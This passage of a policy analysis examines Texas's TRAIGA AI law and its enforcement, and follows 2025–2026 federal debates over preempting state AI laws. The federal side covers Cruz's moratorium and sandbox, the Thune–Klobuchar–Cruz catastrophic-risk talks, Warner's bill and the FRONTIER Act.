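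Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, says that industry pushback and the Trump administration's attitude to regulation killed that bill. In March 2025 Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, without the impact assessments or mandatory bias testing. The Texas House passed it 146–3 in April. The Texas Senate passed an amended version 31–0 on May 23, the day after the US House approved the moratorium, and the Texas House accepted the changes 121–17.

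This history helps both sides. Texas responded to complaints about cost by fixing its bill within months, which is how states are supposed to serve as laboratories for policy. But part of the pressure came from Washington, so it is hard to say what Texas would have passed on its own.

### What it forbids

TRAIGA covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. It has no exemption for small companies. It defines an "artificial intelligence system" as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. This includes chatbots and software that sorts job applications.

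The coverage is very broad, but the prohibitions are narrow, because most of them depend on intent:

- Nobody may develop or deploy AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, self-harm, violence or crime.
- Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, such as a race or religion. Insurers that are subject to their own discrimination rules are exempt, and banks comply if they follow banking law.
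- Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the "sole intent" of violating someone's constitutional rights.
- Nobody may develop or distribute AI with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Intentionally offering a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while posing as a child is also illegal.
- Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, meaning rating people on their behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to unfair treatment or violate their rights. They also may not use it to identify people from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without consent if that would infringe their rights.

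"Sole intent" is very hard to prove. A general-purpose image generator has many legitimate uses, so its developer could let users make sexual deepfakes for years without that being the only purpose.

State agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if it is obvious, and healthcare providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. An ordinary company with a customer service chatbot has no such duty under TRAIGA.

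### Enforcement

Suppose a company in Dallas uses software to screen job applicants, and the software rejects women at twice the rate of equally qualified men. The December 2024 bill would have required the company to prevent this. Under TRAIGA, the attorney general has to prove that the company meant to discriminate, and a disparate impact is not enough by itself. Driscoll notes that the Texas Legislature also told courts to construe the law broadly, so the court that hears the first case about a biased system will have to reconcile that instruction with the intent requirement.

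If the attorney general finds a violation, he must notify the company in writing and wait 60 days. He can't sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise the company owes $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. It also has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The rejected women cannot sue under TRAIGA, though they could still sue under federal employment law.

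Driscoll reported in June 2026 that nobody had yet been sued or fined under TRAIGA. One reason may be that Attorney General Paxton can use the law's special power to demand documents only after a consumer complains through a state website, which he had until September 1, 2026 to set up. He also has little need of TRAIGA, because the Deceptive Trade Practices Act has a lower standard of proof and is easier to use. In May 2026 alone he used that act to sue Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). His complaint against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT promotes self-harm, which is close to what TRAIGA forbids, but he left TRAIGA out. Under TRAIGA he would have had to show that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to promote self-harm.

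Texas has no regular legislative session until 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026), so the law stands as passed. It could get stricter after that. In November 2026, Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the attorney general's office (Klibanoff, 2026), and Abbott lost the governorship. Johnson and the candidate who beat Abbott have both promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

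### TRAIGA under the moratorium

The table applies under either the House ban, which covered every state, or a version of Cruz's text if Texas had accepted the money and its conditions.

| Part of TRAIGA | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on encouraging self-harm or crime and on violating constitutional rights | Frozen | They regulate AI systems specifically and carry civil penalties |
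| Ban on intentional discrimination | Probably frozen | It applies only to AI, though it repeats civil rights law that applies to everyone |
| Ban on AI for child sexual abuse material and deepfakes | Frozen in the ten-year texts, arguable in the five-year one | The five-year text named child sexual abuse material, but as an example of a general law |
| Disclosure by healthcare providers | Frozen | The duty exists only where a provider uses AI |
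| Limits on government use and disclosure by agencies | Arguable | The wording covered them, but a state could still choose how to use AI itself |
| Sandbox | Exempt | Its main purpose is to remove legal obstacles to AI |
| Advisory council | Unaffected | It cannot issue binding rules |
| Override of city rules | Exempt or irrelevant | It removes local restrictions, which the moratorium would have frozen anyway |

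The moratorium would therefore have frozen nearly everything that constrains a private company while keeping nearly everything that helps one. Angela Paxton had a good point about child pornography under the June drafts, at least for TRAIGA's own ban. The House version exempted criminal penalties, so Texas could still have prosecuted people under its criminal code.

The Commerce Department had allocated Texas about $3.3 billion of BEAD money, more than it allocated to any other state. Under Cruz's June 5 draft, Texas would have risked losing whatever it had not yet received if it enforced TRAIGA. Under the $500 million version, as Cruz read it, Texas could have kept both the $3.3 billion and TRAIGA by turning down money from the new fund. Its share of that fund would have been about $39 million if the government had divided it in proportion to existing grants.

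In hindsight, $39 million in exchange for not enforcing TRAIGA looks like a good deal for Texas, since nobody was enforcing the law. But the state also could not have enforced any stronger AI law until 2035, and with the new attorney general and governor, that could matter much more than TRAIGA does.

### The two sandboxes

Texas's sandbox covers state rules, which Cruz's SANDBOX Act would leave in place. The Department of Information Resources, the state's IT agency, can let a company test an AI system without the state licence or registration it would normally need. A company with a driverless van that lacks standard mirrors might want both programmes, the federal one to waive the rule on mirrors and the Texas one to waive a state permit.

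The biggest difference is that Cruz's bill would let the director of OSTP overrule an agency's refusal, while the Texas law gives nobody that power. In Texas, the company needs approval from the department and from any agency that would normally regulate it, and the law sets no deadline after which an agency's silence counts against it.

Texas is more permissive in other ways. It can waive state laws as well as regulations, except for TRAIGA's own prohibitions, whereas Cruz's programme could not waive an Act of Congress. A Texas test lasts up to 36 months, but the department can extend it for "good cause" with no stated maximum, so it could in principle outlast Cruz's ten years. Texas participants report quarterly on performance, risks and user feedback. Cruz would require a report within 72 hours of a harmful incident, which seems better for catching a dangerous product early.

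There is no evidence yet on which design works better. Cruz's bill has not passed, and Texas had announced no participants by June 2026. TRAIGA lets agencies put off duties the legislature has not funded, so a slow start would not necessarily mean that companies are uninterested.

### Cruz and Capriglione

Capriglione has openly disagreed with Cruz. After the Senate vote he said that everybody now realised "how close to impossible it would be to create a federal AI model", and he expected Paxton to enforce TRAIGA actively. Paxton has been active in enforcement, but mostly under other laws.

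Cruz does not seem to have said anything publicly about TRAIGA. Biometric Update counts it as part of the patchwork he complains about, but doesn't quote him on it. In September 2025 he said the moratorium was "not at all dead", and he kept using Colorado as his example of a bad state law. That makes sense, because TRAIGA is a poor target for him. It requires no audits, and it rejects the idea that unequal results prove discrimination. Its seven-member advisory council, appointed by the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the Texas House, is also supposed to look for regulatory capture and for censorship by technology companies, two of Cruz's main concerns.

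TRAIGA also overrides every city and county rule on the use of AI, so the city of Austin cannot write stricter rules than the state. The moratorium Cruz sought would similarly have stopped Texas from enforcing stricter rules than the federal government's. However, TRAIGA also includes the state's own rules on AI, whereas the moratorium came with no federal rules.

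## What a federal law should require before it overrides the states

In 2026 Cruz began negotiating the kind of federal rules that his moratorium lacked. Many of the moratorium's opponents would accept such rules, and some would let them replace state laws. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), so she might accept it if the standard were strong enough. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, favours some preemption, but she said in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) that "the question becomes what's the level?" She added that even senators who share her view disagree on the answer.

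They also disagree about whether states may go further than the federal law. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state can make employers pay more. Congress could write an AI law the same way, or it could make the federal rules a ceiling and stop states from adding to them. Cruz needs something close to a ceiling, because under a floor every state could still add its own requirements.

### The White House revives preemption

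Cruz kept looking for a way to block state AI laws after the 99–1 vote, but by his own account he was no longer leading the effort. "The discussions are ongoing, but it is the White House that is driving," he said in Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order gave a task force at the Justice Department the job of contesting the states' AI laws, and it made any state whose AI laws were "onerous" ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those funds are the money left over once a state has paid for its broadband networks. The funding restriction is close to what Cruz tried to get through the Senate in June 2025, but Congress didn't vote on the order.

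The order is weaker than a statute because a president can't cancel a state law. California's laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The task force also has no general federal AI law to rely on, so it would often have to argue from the Constitution, probably from the Commerce Clause, which Cruz likes to cite.

The White House needed Congress for anything more durable. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Kratsios of OSTP gave House members few details of the national standard the administration planned to propose. On March 20 the administration released a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Cruz had sketched roughly the same thing in his own framework six months earlier, and much of the resulting legislation would have to go through his committee.

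Republicans could not agree on what a federal law should require. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) lists child safety, copyright and data centres as the main points of disagreement. On child safety, some Republicans wanted to make platforms liable for harm, while others preferred transparency rules and parental controls. Cruz had lost Blackburn's support in 2025 over these same kinds of state law.

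Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are right, the saving must depend on what replaces the state laws, since a strict federal law could also slow adoption. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about one in nine.

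### The state laws at stake

Most of the 2026 negotiations were about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Three states have passed laws aimed at the companies that develop them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits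 begin in 2028.

On these points, the laws do not contradict each other. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets both New York's and California's deadlines, and a company that pays for the Illinois audit breaks no rule in the other two states. Companies will have to duplicate some paperwork, and the states may define an incident differently. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford the extra work, and the laws mostly don't cover the small startups that Cruz usually speaks for.

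If Illinois requires an audit of a model sold nationwide, its legislature has in effect decided the matter for Texas too. Cruz's side already makes this argument about California, and it is a better argument here than cost. Supporters of the state laws can reply that without Illinois, no American law would require such an audit. Both points are right, and a federal audit requirement would address them.

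### The Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill

Charlie Bullock, one of the two lawyers who had sided with Cantwell on the moratorium's broadband clause, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Trump administration officials spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and then changed their tone remarkably. He dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

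By September, Cruz was working on a bill about catastrophic risks, though he had dismissed existential dangers as theoretical in 2024. His partners were John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, who were building on an earlier bill of theirs that the Commerce Committee had approved in the previous Congress. Cruz wrote on X that the new bill concerned biological and nuclear threats.

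The terms come from a Reuters report of September 11, whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. They therefore describe what the negotiators were considering, and a final text might have differed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, gives the main ones:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
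- The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe. The negotiators had not settled how much power it would have.
- A company could challenge a block in federal court.
- The federal law would override state AI laws.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

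Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. Under the reported terms, the secretary could ask what the company had done about it, and the company might produce evidence that its safeguards stop the model from answering such questions. If the government was not convinced, it could forbid the release, and the company could sue. The terms do not cover whether the company can release the model while the court is deciding. A company that has to wait could win its case after a rival's newer model had made its own worthless, but if it can release the model in the meantime, the court might rule after someone had used the model to cause harm.

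This differs sharply from the SANDBOX Act, under which an agency's silence can count in a company's favour. Cruz had also said that Europe killed its tech industry by demanding prior approval, and a power to block releases is a form of prior approval. He could fairly answer that the bill was narrow, because it would apply only to a few extreme dangers and a handful of companies, of which Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. That fits his earlier demand for "incremental and targeted" laws. His complaint that large companies use safety rules to hold back small competitors also has little force here, since the bill would not apply to small companies.

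It is much less clear which state laws the bill would preempt. If it overrode only those on catastrophic risk, it would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers, but leave in place TRAIGA and laws like Colorado's 2024 act, which Cruz attacks most. If it overrode every state AI law, it would remove protections against discrimination and deepfakes in exchange for federal rules on biological and nuclear weapons. Democrats who had opposed the moratorium would have found that hard to accept, and so would Blackburn, who had wanted federal protections for children first.

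### How the talks stalled

Cruz scheduled a markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill, for the weeks before the August recess. He cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. In early September he said the committee might hold one that month. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

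A day later the prospects looked worse. Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Cantwell, who was not part of the negotiations, had raised concerns about them on X. On the Senate floor she called for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards". Klobuchar, who was part of the negotiations, also insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Stan identifies who runs the safety tests as the main dispute.

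Trump made an agreement harder to reach by calling fears about AI a "hoax" on social media and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Some Republicans had their own reasons to resist. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* explains that Josh Hawley did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a win, and that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the result.

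On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). He was "frustrated" that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the November election and the new Congress in January. As of early December, the three senators do not seem to have published a text, and there is no sign that Cruz has held a markup.

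### Cruz blocks Warner's bill

Later on September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner said he had cut the bill down as far as possible, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White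 House* (2026).

Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety, but that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said a federal standard had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

The complaint about haste is reasonable, since Warner's bill did not yet have a number and he was asking the Senate to create a new regulator without a committee vote. But Cruz's negotiations were at least as closed, because nobody outside them had seen a text. In 2025 he had also put his moratorium into a budget bill that needed no Democratic votes.

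It isn't clear what Cruz wanted the judges to do. He may have meant that a company should be able to appeal to a court, as his own bill allows, or that a judge should approve a restriction before it took effect. Either would be a real check on the board. The SANDBOX Act has no such check when the White House overrules an agency that wants to keep a safety rule, so Cruz seems to want independent review mainly when the government restricts a company.

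Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market flotations in history would really regulate themselves. The same day, Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and said that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep the moratorium in 2025, also thought regulation should start with industry.

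### Whether stricter state laws would survive

In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. That was shorter than even the five-year moratorium and, unlike the moratorium, would have come with federal rules. A time limit also partly answers the worry that Congress will write one law and then fail to keep up with the technology.

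Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, but thought its "sweeping" preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. He wanted Congress to fix it and pass it.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Those subjects are at the centre of the California, New York and Illinois laws. If "new" means "later than this act", existing state laws might survive, but if it means "additional to this act", they would not.

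On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The table shows how each proposal would affect one state rule, the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

| Proposal | Do stricter state laws survive? | Effect on Illinois's audits |
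|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Not for three years, if they concern AI development | Probably on hold until 2030, if the law took effect in early 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Not if they impose "new substantive obligations" on the three subjects | Blocked, unless "new" spares laws that states have already passed |
| Trahan's revision, November | Yes, if they are more protective | They continue if they are stricter than the federal rule |
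| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz terms, September | Apparently not | Probably blocked, depending on the scope of the preemption |
| Warner's bill, September | Probably, since Cruz objected that a federal standard must address the patchwork | They probably continue |

The "more protective" standard will be hard to apply in some cases. A state might require a more thorough audit than the federal law but let the company choose its own auditor, and a court would have to decide whether that protects people more or less. Other cases would be easy, since New York's 72-hour deadline is clearly more protective than a federal deadline of 30 days would be.

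Under a federal floor, companies would have to follow a new federal law and could still face stricter rules in any state, so they would accept regulation without getting the uniformity they wanted. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, when its preemption was stronger, and the revision gives CCIA less reason to support it. Cruz would presumably object for the same reason.

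A federal ceiling on state rules matters less when the federal standard is strong. If federal law already required independent audits and quick incident reports, few states would have much reason to add their own, and their residents would lose little from a ceiling. Cantwell's position makes sense on this view. But Republican votes are harder to get for a stricter standard, especially while Trump opposes restrictions on AI companies. Cruz had got as far as discussing a power to block models in exchange for preemption, which suggests that such a deal is possible.

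Lawmakers also disagree about which agency should be in charge. Warner and Trahan both want the Commerce Department, and Trahan argues that this would keep the work in public view rather than inside the national security agencies. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, while Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. If the chosen agency were weak, it would be harder to justify taking enforcement away from the states.

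### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Unless Warner's bill and the FRONTIER Act pass before then, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had asked Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, to create a bipartisan select committee on AI at the start of the new Congress, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Depending on its powers, such a committee could take over some of the work that has gone through the Commerce Committee, where Cruz has had the most influence.

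Cruz will lose the chairmanship in any case. Cantwell would ordinarily take over, and Cruz would become the committee's senior Republican, as he was when Democrats last held the Senate. He could no longer schedule or cancel a markup, or write the committee's part of a budget bill. Democrats who preferred to wait until after the election now have a much better bargaining position, and Trahan's move to a floor may be an early sign of it.

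They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and if Trump vetoes a bill, they will need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Cruz can offer some of those votes, and he has good reason to ask for preemption in return.
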